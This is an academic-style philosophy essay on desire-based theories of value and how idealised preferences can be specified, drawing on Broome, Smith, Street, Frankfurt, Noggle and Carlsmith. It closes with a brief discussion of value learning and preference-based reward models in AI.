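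Mamou's own answer is that decision theory was never meant to judge how people describe their options. Leonard Savage, one of its founders, required the description of a decision to include everything relevant, which Mamou takes to mean everything the person cares about. Decision theorists start from that description and check only whether her preferences are consistent. We need a separate theory of which description is right for her, but that theory can appeal to what she cares about without judging whether she ought to care about it. If so, a moderate Humean can limit redescription, which Broome denies.

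A preference needn't correspond to any possible choice, so Maurice could have a preference between two ways of staying at home even though nothing he could ever do would reveal it. Greaves and Lederman, discussing a different problem, follow Kenneth Arrow in pointing out that an incurably ill person can prefer being well although he has no way to bring it about. We can also make sense of someone's preferring to be Queen Victoria rather than Spartacus.

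The Humean can therefore give transitivity some force without adopting Broome's rules. The woman with the tickets is inconsistent if she doesn't care which city she turned down, and whether she cares is a fact about her psychology. But on this defence, she could also become consistent by starting to care about the difference, and keep all three of her original preferences. Likewise, if the undecided Hugo came to care about being the sort of man who gives up a good reputation only for a quiet life, he could keep his wish to ruin his colleague and have no cycle to repair. A Humean has no grounds for calling this solution worse than any other.

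### Is coherence itself a normative standard?

One remaining question is why a person's preferences should obey these rules. If someone doesn't mind being inconsistent, a critic can say that the demand for coherence comes from the theorist rather than from anything the person wants.

Niko Kolodny has doubted that people have any reason to be coherent for its own sake. John Broome summarises one of Kolodny's arguments in a comment listed in *Publications to 5 July 2023* (Broome 2023). Kolodny argues that if we are disposed to do what we have reason to do, we don't need a separate disposition to be coherent. Suppose the woman with the tickets has good reasons to rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third. If she follows those reasons, her preferences won't form a cycle, and she needn't think about consistency.

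Broome replies that we can't follow reasons well unless we are disposed to be coherent, because we often have to draw inferences to find out what our reasons require. This seems true, but it makes coherence part of thinking competently and doesn't show that the woman has a reason to remove a cycle that does her no harm. Broome also thinks there may be such a thing as reasoning with preferences, but he finds it hard to distinguish from reasoning with beliefs about which things are better. If it were reasoning with beliefs, desire-based theorists would have a problem, because they think preferences make things better for people, rather than represent them as already better.

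Kolodny's argument is awkward for her too. It works most easily if there are reasons for and against our preferences that don't depend on those preferences. She thinks reasons come from desires, so she can't explain what is wrong with the cycle by saying that one of the three preferences fails to match the woman's reasons. Until someone chooses how to repair the cycle, it may be unclear what the woman's reasons are.

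Broome separates rationality from normativity, which concerns what people ought to do or have reason to do. Whether someone is rational depends only on her mind, whereas what she ought to do can also depend on the world outside it. The man who mistakes petrol for gin may be rational when he reaches for the bottle, though he ought not to drink from it. Similarly, rationality might require the woman to be consistent even if she has no reason to be. A theorist of well-being could accept this, because she uses coherence to describe the ideal person and doesn't have to claim that the actual person ought to be coherent. But she still has to explain why the coherent version's preferences count, and "because that version is more rational" is a weaker answer if being rational gives nobody a reason to do anything.

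The opposing view is that some coherence is part of having preferences at all, so requiring it doesn't impose an outside standard. If someone swapped her holiday tickets in every direction, with no pattern and no explanation, we would have no grounds for saying that she had any preferences among the cities, even very unusual ones. On this view, a theorist who requires some coherence is only making sure that there are preferences for her theory to count. Dorsey gives a similar reason for requiring a person's attitudes to be minimally coherent.

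This is plausible, but it can't justify all of transitivity. We understand what the woman with the tickets prefers in each of her three choices, and we had to understand this to see that her preferences form a cycle. If having preferences required complete consistency, nobody could have inconsistent ones, and there would be no preferences to correct by applying the axioms.

Broome has a stronger argument for transitivity. He thinks that transitivity is part of what "better" means, so if rational preferences are judgements about which option is better, they have to be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this argument with an example in which someone compares the first car with the second by speed, the second with the third by safety, and the third with the first by looks. Some philosophers see no reason why her preferences should be transitive. A desire-based theorist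 can't easily use Broome's argument, because a judgement that one car is better is true or false, and desire-based theories rely on attitudes that are neither.

However, she can borrow part of it. If "better for her" can't be circular, circular preferences can't settle what is better for anyone. This gives the theorist a reason to require consistency whether or not the person cares about it, without assuming anything about which things are good. But the requirement applies to the theory's ranking, and the theorist could meet it without changing the person's preferences. She could say that none of the three cities is better for the woman than any other, or that there is no fact about which is best for the woman until she makes up her mind.

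## Can fit with a person's whole outlook remove bad desires?

Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Her preferences can still satisfy every axiom of decision theory, but most of us would say that her malice doesn't fit with the rest of her. Whole-outlook coherence requires a person's desires, values and principles to support one another, not just avoid contradiction. It could give a desire-based theorist a reason, based on Harriet's own outlook, to discount her malice.

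The usual model is reflective equilibrium, a method Rawls described for moral thinking. Someone begins with judgements about particular cases, such as that punishing an innocent man was wrong, and looks for principles that explain them. If a principle has a consequence she can't accept, she gives up the principle or changes her mind about the case. She can revise any of her judgements, and she stops when they all support one another.

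People can revise desires in a similar way. A woman who gives to a hospice, visits a lonely neighbour and sends money after earthquakes might realise that she wants to relieve suffering in general. This general desire makes sense of the particular ones, and it might lead her to care about prisoners, whom she had never thought about. If she also enjoys seeing a rival in trouble, that enjoyment doesn't fit with her general desire, and she is under some pressure to lose it.

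### Harriet and Hugo revise their outlooks

Suppose that Harriet and Hugo have accurate beliefs and five commitments each. Four of Harriet's conflict with cruelty, and four of Hugo's support it.

| | Harriet | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She wants to comfort people in distress | He wants people to fear him |
| 2 | She admires kindness | He admires people who crush their rivals |
| 3 | She thinks nobody deserves to suffer for being annoying | He thinks pity is a weakness |
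| 4 | She wants her colleagues to be able to rely on her | He wants his colleague to suffer |
| 5 | She wants her co-worker to suffer | He wants to comfort a trainee who is often in tears |

We can crudely measure fit by adding 1 for each pair of commitments that support each other and subtracting 1 for each pair that conflict. Harriet's first four commitments make six supporting pairs, and her fifth conflicts with each of them, so her score is 6 − 4 = 2, the same as Hugo's.

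| Change | Result for Harriet | Result for Hugo | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the fifth commitment | She loses her malice | He loses his kindness to the trainee | 6 |
| Reverse the fifth | She wishes her co-worker well | He wants the trainee to suffer too | 10 |
| Reverse the first four | She becomes thoroughly cruel | He becomes thoroughly kind | 10 |

The last two changes produce equally good fit, so fit alone doesn't favour Harriet becoming kinder. The theorist also needs a rule that people should change as little as possible. This rule seems reasonable, because the revised Harriet has to speak for the actual one and should therefore keep as much of her outlook as she can.

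With that rule, whole-outlook coherence removes Harriet's malice without assuming that cruelty isn't worth wanting, which the axioms couldn't do. But it also makes Hugo worse, because his revised outlook no longer gives him a reason to comfort the trainee.

Even Harriet's improvement depends on how strong her commitments are. If her malice had a strength of 6 and each of her other four commitments a strength of 1, she would lose less by reversing those four than by reversing the malice.

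### Would rational people converge?

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people who deliberated fully rationally would end up with the same desires, whatever desires they started with. He mostly accepted Williams's account of deliberation, which he took to require having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones and deliberating correctly. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) explains that Smith added freedom from depression and similar conditions, and a concern that one's desires as a whole be coherent and justified. Hills's *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (2008) describes the last addition as making desires "systematically justifiable", and argues that rational deliberation doesn't need it.

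Smith thought that there would be no normative reasons at all unless all possible fully rational people, those whose desires are beyond rational criticism, converged in what they desire. Agreement among everyone who actually exists wouldn't be enough. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines that all actual people want only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Other possible people might agree on something else, so pleasure would still be an arbitrary thing to want.

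Tastes look like an immediate counterexample, since we have no reason to expect rational people to agree about beer and wine. Smith replied that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. He prefers beer, but he can agree that if he came to prefer wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar that serves good wine. Sobel thinks this is a clear virtue of Smith's theory, because it lets the theory handle tastes about as well as a Humean theory can.

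The reply doesn't extend to everything people care about. Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach, but he is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is different, because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Gibbard calls this second kind of attitude an ideal. Sobel points out that Smith needs rational people to agree about which of their preferences are ideals, and to share those ideals. But some ideals are personal, and full convergence would rule them out. For example, someone might want to dress fashionably even if she stopped caring about clothes, without thinking that anyone who disagrees is irrational.

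One of Smith's arguments for requiring so much agreement about reasons was that people who disagree about them would otherwise be talking past each other, each about reasons relative to herself. Sobel replies that two people can disagree about the reasons of a third. If they are discussing whether Ines should take the hill farm, a Humean can say that one of them is right about what Ines would want after proper deliberation, just as one of them might be right about how red wine affects her body.

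Smith also argued that if people didn't converge, their reasons would depend on what they happened to want, and that something so arbitrary can't have authority. The second claim assumes what a Humean denies. Sobel happens to like chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and that seems enough to give him a reason to choose it. He adds that if Smith were right, a failure to converge would leave nobody with a reason to avoid pain. That is much harder to believe than the claim that some reasons are arbitrary.

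People might converge even if reasons don't require it. Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped settle disputes that once looked hopeless. But as Sobel says, much of this agreement came from arguments with factual mistakes, or from people in a poor position to object. Often the people who agreed already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Smith needs cases in which people with radically different outlooks agreed because of facts and logic.

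Smith also can't allow exceptions. If even one fully rational criminal kept his desires, Smith's condition for an act to be right would fail. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* stresses this in discussing Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal, whom Smith had accused of intellectual arrogance.

Smith now concedes that people's desires can be general, coherent and unified and still differ arbitrarily. His 1994 book also relied on the idea that when people argue about what is desirable and change their beliefs, their desires change too. He now thinks this fails, and he uses two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, to show why. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon comes to believe in principles that people could justify to one another. We can't say that one of them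 started from bad premises unless we already know what is desirable, and we were supposed to learn that from the convergence of ideal reasoners. In the book, Smith had blamed failures to converge on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he admits that he couldn't explain what these were without assuming which conclusions were right.

### Street and the coherent Caligula

Sharon Street, a constructivist, accepts the divergence that Smith wanted to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivists as people who think that normative truths don't depend on normative facts that are independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street argues that the important part of such a view is the "practical standpoint", the outlook of someone who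 already values things, rather than the procedure. On her Humean version, a claim about a person's reasons is true if it follows from within that person's standpoint.

Schwartz and Velasco discuss Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. Ann's values, presumably together with facts about calculators, imply that she does have a reason to buy one. So Street can say that Ann is mistaken, but only by Ann's own standards. Other people's low opinion of counting grass doesn't affect Ann's reasons.

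Street usually writes about valuing and judging rather than desiring. But her theory does well on the three tests for a desire-based theory, since a person's reasons come from her standpoint, standpoints differ, and the theory doesn't assume that anything in particular is worth valuing.

Kantian constructivists think that every standpoint has something in common. Christine Korsgaard argues that we give our ends value by choosing them. She concludes that we must value our capacity to choose ends, which she calls our humanity, and that we can't consistently value it only in ourselves. She says that a Mafioso can't justify what he does on principles that apply to everyone, and therefore fails as a rational agent. If this is right, Hugo's outlook is less coherent than it looks.

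The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two important objections. Some critics think Korsgaard has assumed, without saying so, that humanity is valuable. Others deny that a condition of something's value must itself be valuable. An illness, for example, is a condition of the value of its cure, but the illness isn't valuable. Hugo could therefore accept that nothing would matter to him if he couldn't choose ends, and still not value his colleague's capacity to choose them. Korsgaard replies that her principles are part of what it is to be a rational agent, just as providing shelter is part of what it is to be a house. Smith's more recent argument takes a similar approach.

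The hardest case for Street is Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs or conflicting values, so her theory implies that he has most reason to torture people. In a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she accepts that such "ideally coherent eccentrics" are possible. She suggests that we shouldn't rely too much on our linguistic intuitions here, because they may be about moral reasons, which can differ from what someone has reason to do overall.

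That may explain some of our resistance to her conclusion. Her theory also allows the rest of us to have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up, since our reasons come from our own standpoints. But someone could accept both points and still find it incredible that anything counts in favour of torturing people for fun.

### Future Tuesday Indifference

Street's title refers to a man Parfit imagined, who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather be in agony next Tuesday than have a mild pain on Wednesday. He doesn't believe pain hurts less on Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, although the man needn't have made any factual mistake.

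Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways Street interprets the case. In one, the man starts to care when Tuesday arrives. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it, almost as if someone else had taken over his body. Sobel's transfer principle would give this man a reason on Monday not to book the operation, because he will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid the pain.

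On the other interpretation, he doesn't care about the pain even on Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy, and supposes that by nature he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy doesn't seem so irrational, because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays in the ordinary way.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. He may simply prefer to have pain when it won't make him suffer. Chappell thinks we should instead imagine a man whose psychology is the same every day and who disregards Tuesday's pains because they fall on a Tuesday. If he mistakenly thought it was Wednesday, the pains would feel as bad as ever.

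Chappell then offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would produce the Tuesday suffering, perhaps by convincing him that it was Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

Chappell has a good objection to the attempt to make Indy seem sane, but claims only that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems *intuitively* irrational. The man who chooses the Tuesday machine needn't contradict himself, so the case still supports Street's claim that coherent eccentrics are possible. It also makes the consequences of her theory look worse.

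Chappell's machine raises a further problem for theories that count informed desires. While the man is in it, he desperately wants the agony to stop, but only because he wrongly thinks it is Wednesday. If he knew what day it was, he wouldn't care, so the theorist seems to have to discount the man's desire as a mistake.

### Generality, unity and depth

The obvious complaint about the man's attitude to Tuesdays is that it is arbitrary. Smith required desires to be suitably general, and caring about pain on every day of the week is more general than caring about it on only six. A theorist could make the same complaint about Hugo, who minds his own pain but not his colleague's. Perhaps the difference between two people is as arbitrary as the difference between two days.

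But a ban on such distinctions would also count against a mother's special love for her own daughter. If the theorist replies that being someone's daughter matters and being someone's rival doesn't, she is deciding which differences are worth caring about, as Broome thought a Humean would have to do about Maurice, and that decision relies on a substantive standard. The ban also wouldn't affect a Caligula who wanted everyone to suffer, including himself.

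Another possible standard is unity, on which an outlook is better if fewer independent aims lie behind it. This standard is procedural, but it doesn't help remove cruel desires, since Caligula's outlook is extremely unified. Ordinary people do much worse by this standard. Someone who loves her husband, chess and the Welsh coast has three concerns that no single principle connects, and there seems to be nothing wrong with her. In Hugo's case, a love of domination could unify everything except his kindness to the trainee.

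Explanatory depth has a similar problem. Harriet's concern for other people's welfare might explain four of her commitments, and Hugo's belief that the strong should dominate the weak might explain four of his, so neither principle does better if we count the commitments each explains. If the theorist objects that Hugo's principle doesn't explain why suffering is *worth* wanting, she is asking for an explanation in terms of worth, which Harriet's principle can provide only if other people's welfare is worth wanting.

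It is also unclear why a desire-based theorist should care about unity or depth. Scientists look for unified theories at least partly because they expect them to be true. A desire-based theorist can't recommend unified desires for that reason, since she denies that there is an independent value for them to match.

Smith offers a partial answer. People do revise their moral principles to make them more general and unified, and he thinks that at least some of the intrinsic desires connected with such principles are under the same pressure. He says that Parfit's criticisms show at best that some intrinsic desires are not under this pressure. The pressure plausibly applies to Harriet's belief that nobody deserves to suffer for being annoying, but less plausibly to a love of chess.

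The theorist could instead restrict what goes into the revision. Rawls began with "considered" judgements, which people make when they aren't upset, frightened or otherwise likely to judge badly. Excluding what Hugo thinks when he is angry is procedural, but Hugo may be calm and still want his colleague to suffer. Excluding whatever he thinks because he is cruel would work only because the theorist has already decided that cruelty is bad.

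She might also point out that nobody has only five commitments. A real Hugo might love his parents, want friends and feel sick at the sight of blood, and most of what he cared about might conflict with cruelty. This reply doesn't need a substantive standard, and it may well be true of most people. Street thinks that the reasons humans share depend on similarities in their nature and circumstances. But the theorist can't rely on such similarities to exclude every bad desire that a possible person could have.

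### Desires that every agent needs

Having given up on his earlier argument for convergence, Smith now tries to derive some shared desires from what it is to be an agent:

1. Some kinds of thing have a standard built into them. A parasite lives off its host, so one parasite is better *as a parasite* than another if it does this more successfully. An agent forms beliefs about how to satisfy its desires and acts on them, so we can rank agents in a similar way.
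2. An ideal agent does what he has most reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning that he would still do so if his circumstances were different.
3. If an ideal agent needs only coherent desires, knowledge of the means to satisfy them and self-control, his success is fragile. His present and future desires may conflict, and other people may get in his way unless they share his aims, are weaker than he is or can't reach him.
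4. His success would be more robust if all agents wanted everyone to have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and also wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities.
5. So an agent who lacks these two desires is open to rational criticism.

Smith calls them desires to help and not to interfere. The second protects other people's desires only if satisfying them doesn't require interfering with someone else's. Hugo's wish to make his colleague suffer would presumably fail that condition. If his ideal self strongly wanted to help her and not to interfere with her, his malice would also fit less well with the rest of his outlook. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) develops the idea into two moral principles that people have to weigh against each other, one similar to a deontological principle and the other to a consequentialist one.

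The fifth step is the most doubtful. The standards for being a good parasite don't give anyone a reason to become one, and Hugo could accept that he is a poor specimen of an agent without minding. Enoch made a similar objection to earlier arguments of this kind, including Korsgaard's. He asked why someone shouldn't be content to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aims agents must have. Smith could reply that Hugo can't avoid being an agent, because he acts. But Smith also counts magpies and great white sharks as agents, so Hugo can be an agent without being anywhere near ideal.

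A desire that would be useful if everyone had it may also not be useful to Hugo. Smith's ideal agents live among other ideal agents, who won't interfere with them, but Hugo works in an ordinary office, where his colleagues may still get in his way even if he wants to help them. Smith can answer that he is comparing theories of what an ideal agent is, not advising Hugo on how to succeed. He would then have to explain why a theory of reasons is more likely to be true if agents who followed it would succeed more robustly. A theory on which people had a reason only to sit still might do well by that measure, although Smith could say that its ideal agents would barely exercise their capacities.

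Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that a desire-based theory can exclude Hugo's malice. Smith calls his new conception of reasons "anti-Humean", and it is partly a generator in the sense used earlier. Hugo's ideal self must want to help his colleague no matter what Hugo originally wanted, so his original desires can't explain why he has a reason to help her.

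## Can people's own standards settle how they are idealised?

Smith's ideal agent has to want to help people whether or not the actual person cares about them. A theorist could stay closer to the actual person by letting each person supply the standard for correcting her own desires:

> X is good for A if and only if, and because, A would want X after a correction that follows standards A herself accepts.

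Harriet's own standard, that people ought not to want others to suffer, would then exclude her malice. The theory applies that standard only because she accepts it, just as an airline can serve each passenger a meal her religion allows without judging whether eating pork is wrong. So the proposal seems to pass the independence test.

Harriet might not recognise this as her own view, though. She presumably thinks it would be bad to want others to suffer even if she came to accept a different standard. If accepting a standard means believing it is correct, her acceptance can be true or false, so it isn't a desire in the sense that matters here. The theorist needs an attitude that is a kind of wanting and still has authority over a person's other wants.

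### Desires a person disowns

Harry Frankfurt's work on the will offers a candidate. Frankfurt (2005), in *I. Taking Ourselves Seriously II. Getting It Right*, starts from people's ability to step back from their desires and respond to them. If someone accepts a desire as expressing what she really wants, she *identifies* with it, and its object becomes one of her goals. She can instead *externalise* it, refusing to let it count as a reason for anything, so that it is just something that happens in her, like a muscle spasm. Frankfurt says that merely having a desire gives a person a problem, not a reason, because she has to decide whether to identify with the desire or externalise it.

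In Frankfurt's example, a man who loves his son suddenly feels a desire to kill him and is horrified by it. Firing his pistol at the boy might well satisfy the desire, but Frankfurt denies that the man has even a weak, outweighed reason to fire. Even if the desire were irresistible, it would have no more authority over him than a tyrant has.

If Harriet externalises her malice, her co-worker's suffering also drops out of consideration. That is more satisfying than counting the malice and hoping that her other desires outweigh it. But wishing she didn't have the desire may not be enough to externalise it. Frankfurt thinks people identify with most of their desires by default, sometimes only "in weary resignation". Harriet might wish she were nicer but resign herself to wanting her co-worker to fail. On this account, the desire would still be hers and so would count.

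Lewis defined valuing as desiring to desire. Frankfurt's notion of caring is a little more demanding, because someone who cares about a thing wants to *go on* wanting it. A man who idly flicks away a crumb may not object to his urge to do so, but he wouldn't mind if it vanished. Hugo, who wants his colleague to be miserable, cares about this in Frankfurt's sense if he would be sorry to notice that desire weakening.

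None of this counts against Hugo. Frankfurt describes the unity of a person's will as "purely structural". It implies nothing about what she wants, so Hugo's will can be as unified as a saint's. He can also disown the wrong desires. In the earlier example, he wanted to comfort a trainee but thought pity was a weakness. If he externalises his pity, he loses that reason to comfort her.

Frankfurt recognises one kind of irrationality in what people want. He agrees with Hume that someone who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger makes no logical mistake, but he calls this person "volitionally irrational" because the rest of us couldn't bring ourselves to make that choice. These limits on what we can choose come from things human beings can't help caring about, such as staying alive, being healthy, having some contact with other people and not being in constant pain. By this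 standard, Parfit's man who is indifferent to his own future agony has a deformed will, though he hasn't overlooked anything.

This doesn't help with Hugo, since wanting a rival to suffer is a common motive and easy to understand. It also takes the theorist away from people's own standards. If a man lacks the concerns that most of us can't help having, we are condemning his preferences on the basis of our wills, not his own.

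### Desires at the core of the self

Harriet could still ask why disowning a desire should deprive it of authority. In answer, Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, compares a person's desires to a web, in which a few general desires at the core support many particular ones at the edge. The core includes basic desires, such as those for food and love, and the projects and values that make someone who she is. A desire belongs to the core if she can't contemplate losing it without contemplating a change in her identity.

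Noggle thinks second-order desires usually have authority because they express core desires. If the two conflict, the core desire takes priority. Suppose Harriet wants to lose her malice only because she read in a magazine that it is bad for her skin, while rivalry with this co-worker has shaped her whole working life. On Noggle's theory, her malice would then have more authority than her wish to lose it. In the more natural version of the story, kindness is part of her core and malice is peripheral, so her wish has more authority.

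Noggle proposes a limited idealisation, which corrects a person's peripheral beliefs and desires but leaves the core intact. An adviser who had seen the world from every possible outlook would have seen it as a Jesuit monk and as a neo-Nazi, both of whom Noggle could conceivably become. He sees no reason to care what such an adviser wants. His theory also deals with Carlsmith's altruist, who knew that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. Reading it would change her core, so the theorist can leave the novel out of her idealisation.

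Noggle also has a reply to Enoch. A person's peripheral desires often rest on false beliefs, and Noggle corrects these desires to bring them closer to what she most deeply wants, not to detect value more accurately.

A drawback of this view is that nobody's core can be mistaken. If a woman grew up in a cult and has built her life around its leader, limited idealisation will help her serve him better. Noggle would say that whether to remain that sort of person isn't a question about her well-being. He compares that question to choosing which game to play, rather than choosing a move in chess.

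Many real cases fall in between. Noggle takes one from Rosati, about a man he calls Randy, who has organised his life around Ayn Rand's defence of selfishness. Following it makes him rude and dogmatic, so he has few friends, and he badly wants some. If his commitments to selfishness and to having friends both belong to his core, he can use the rest of his values to decide which to give up, but he will partly be deciding who to be. Noggle admits there is no sharp line between core and edge, and thinks that as the changes get larger, people have to rely more on moral ideals, or on ideals of an admirable life.

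A theorist of well-being can accept this division. It helps a desire-based theorist of reasons much less, because she also has to explain what reason Randy has to choose one kind of life over another, without appealing to ideals that apply to him regardless of what he wants.

Noggle suspects that most evil people are conflicted, so getting what they want frustrates some good desire at their core. But he thinks a theory of well-being should allow that evil people might flourish by satisfying evil desires, and even that this is part of what makes them evil. If Hugo's malice belongs to his core, the theory has to protect it.

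### Can a person's actual attitudes choose the procedure?

Carlsmith raises three objections to letting someone's actual attitudes determine how to idealise her. The first is that people are often torn about how to reflect. On some days, someone might trust her intuitions about particular cases, and on others, simple general principles. We can't settle this by telling her to use the method she would choose on ideal reflection, just as we can't help a committee that disagrees about voting systems by telling it to use the best system to vote on them.

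Supporters of the proposal sometimes assume that each person is already committed to some way of working out her values, and that idealising only carries it out. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a plan. Suppose Bob has to design a parliament of his possible selves. His design might depend on the weather, his breakfast or which books he had read first, and so might his judgement about which design represents him best.

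His second objection is that Harriet's malice and her wish to be rid of it are both desires, and it is unclear why the wish should take priority simply because it is about another desire. The same goes for a person's wish to be consistent, which is only one of her desires but is often used to eliminate others. Carlsmith says this objection may be surmountable, and Noggle's appeal to depth is probably the best attempt to answer it. But depth doesn't always bring authority. A woman may hate the habit of deference that her parents drilled into her as a girl, even if it supports half of her adult desires. Noggle can side with her only if the hatred comes from something equally central.

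The third objection is that nothing can show a person's chosen standard to be wrong, because it judges everything else. Suppose a man believes in following simple general principles wherever they lead, and then learns that this method would make him care no more about his brother than about strangers. He might reasonably take this as a reason to distrust the method rather than to care less about his brother. A theorist can allow for this by letting all the man's attitudes count against one another, but then she has returned to whole-outlook coherence and no longer has a separate standard for judging his desires.

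People's standards can also conflict with the rest of an idealised-preference theory. A woman might want to settle her beliefs at twenty and never hear anything that could disturb them. Nearly all idealisers want the ideal person to have more information than the actual one, but that would violate this woman's own standards.

### Can her idealised attitudes choose it?

We would make the definition circular by replying that she wouldn't want to close her mind at twenty if she knew better. That reply uses her idealised attitudes to choose the procedure for idealising her, and we can't say what those attitudes are until we have a procedure.

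The theorist could look for a procedure that approves of itself:

> Procedure P is right for A if and only if A would choose P after going through P.

We can apply this test without already knowing which procedure is right. Unfortunately, it is very easy to pass:

1. Suppose P gives A a new set of values.
2. A now wants to promote those values.
3. If she hadn't gone through P, she would have promoted something else.
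4. So she will probably be glad that she went through P.

The argument works equally well whether P is a philosophy seminar or brainwashing. Carlsmith points out that someone who brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as the moment he came to see the truth. The test could still rule out some procedures, since one that used lies to make people value honesty might leave them ashamed of how they had acquired the value. But Hugo might be as grateful for a treatment that made him crueller as for one that made him kind.

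A compromise would be to use idealised attitudes but stop after a fixed amount of checking. Carlsmith considers defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies to check each step. He sees no reason to choose these numbers over a hundred copies or a billion years, or to leave the checkers unchecked. If he only wanted good advice, he could stop when he ran out of time or money. But on this theory, the result of the process *makes* things valuable for him, and wherever he stops, he can imagine a longer process that would have caught a mistake.

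Frankfurt would stop much earlier. He thinks that someone who suspends all her convictions can't begin to work out what to care about, so she has to start from what she already cares about. This ends the regress in her actual attitudes, which may conflict. Frankfurt leaves open whether we should ask instead what she would care about if she were properly acquainted with things, and says that this would still be a straightforward question of fact. If Carlsmith is right about Bob, that question may have no single answer.

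### Small steps and agreement

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal precisely without listing what is valuable. He thought his proposal wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In a later comment on Carlsmith's essay, he suggested idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. A person might first imagine herself with more time and no urgent dangers, and then let that version of herself decide what to improve.

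This improves on self-approval, because the person has to approve each change beforehand. Someone who doesn't want to care only about paperclips won't agree to treatment she knows would make her do so. But a series of steps, each approved in advance, can still have an unacceptable result. Suppose each self trusts any successor who shares 99% of her concerns. After a hundred steps, the last self might share none of the concerns of the first, who would be appalled by her. If we also require the first self to approve of the last, her actual attitudes are again the final standard.

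Small steps also do little to solve the problem Hugo raises. He would happily accept more time and a better memory, but he could refuse any step he expected to make him soft.

Christiano wouldn't be surprised by these problems. He thinks an idealised self's judgement is a useful guide to what is good, but agrees with Carlsmith that it doesn't work as a definition. He expects the simple version of his method to lose its value once it has dealt with the most obvious problems. He says that even the easy steps involve value judgements, because different ways of idealising someone may balance her conflicting desires differently.

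The theorist might instead hope that the choice of procedure doesn't matter. If small steps, a parliament and a long period of solitary thought would all leave someone with the same values, nobody has to say which procedure is right for that person. Carlsmith allows that this could happen, and that partial agreement would still be useful. People who can't agree on a voting system may all reject one under which everybody loses. But relying on agreement between procedures has the same weakness as relying on agreement between different routes to full information, because we need a reason to exclude procedures such as brainwashing.

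### Choosing which selves to heed

Carlsmith concludes that people can't leave it entirely to their hypothetical selves to settle how they are idealised. Suppose you should do whatever you would do if you were fully informed, and then you become fully informed. You ask what you should do, and the answer is whatever you would do in this situation. But you would try to find out what you should do, so you keep returning to the same question until you simply make a choice. He thinks people have to make such choices throughout idealisation, for instance about whether to trust an adviser with a brain the size of a galaxy.

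Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure leads to it. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith calls this outlook closer to existentialism than to a belief in independent values.

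Frankfurt thinks people can't start or stop loving something just by deciding to, which gives some reason to doubt that the friend is so free. The friend presumably recoils from Voldemort because he already cares about not being cruel. If so, his present concerns explain his decision, and he hasn't created a new standard. If none of his concerns favoured either option, choosing might create a standard. But then it is hard to see how he could choose wrongly, and Carlsmith admits that choices like these still feel as if they could be terrible mistakes. Carlsmith also says he hasn't fully worked the view out.

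On either interpretation, the view remains desire-based, at least if choosing counts as a favouring attitude. Only a person's own concerns and choices make things valuable for her, and other people's may differ. But the view gives up the claim that an idealised self is an authoritative standard. Condition C now has no definite content until a person decides which of her hypothetical selves to listen to.

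Carlsmith accepts this. He says the version he favours mostly reduces to two mundane observations: people can make instrumental mistakes about what they value, and they can choose how much authority to give various procedures and hypothetical selves. A theorist who follows him can still tell the thirsty man not to drink the petrol and, with Sobel's help, tell the woman that the marriage she would get isn't the one she wants. But if the theorist tells Hugo that one of his better-informed selves came to pity his colleague, Hugo can decide not to listen to that self, and on this theory he needn't be making a mistake.

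## What does this mean for AI systems that learn human values?

If an AI system acts on Hugo's behalf, its developers have to decide what it should do when he wants one thing now and would want another on reflection. This is a problem in value learning, where an AI system infers what people value from their behaviour, statements or reflection.

A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of a model's answers they prefer, and the developers turn these preferences into a reward function, a formula that scores answers. They then adjust the model until its answers score highly. This method doesn't require anyone to define values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most of them use preferences as a stand-in for values, without defining values. Their sample may exaggerate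 how common this is, because they looked for papers that cite four influential ones, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles.

Developers have to choose which preferences a system should aim at and find out what those preferences are, and solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A developer might know exactly how to idealise Hugo's preferences but be unable to tell from his behaviour what he wants. Another who could read his mind might still not know which of his desires the system should serve.

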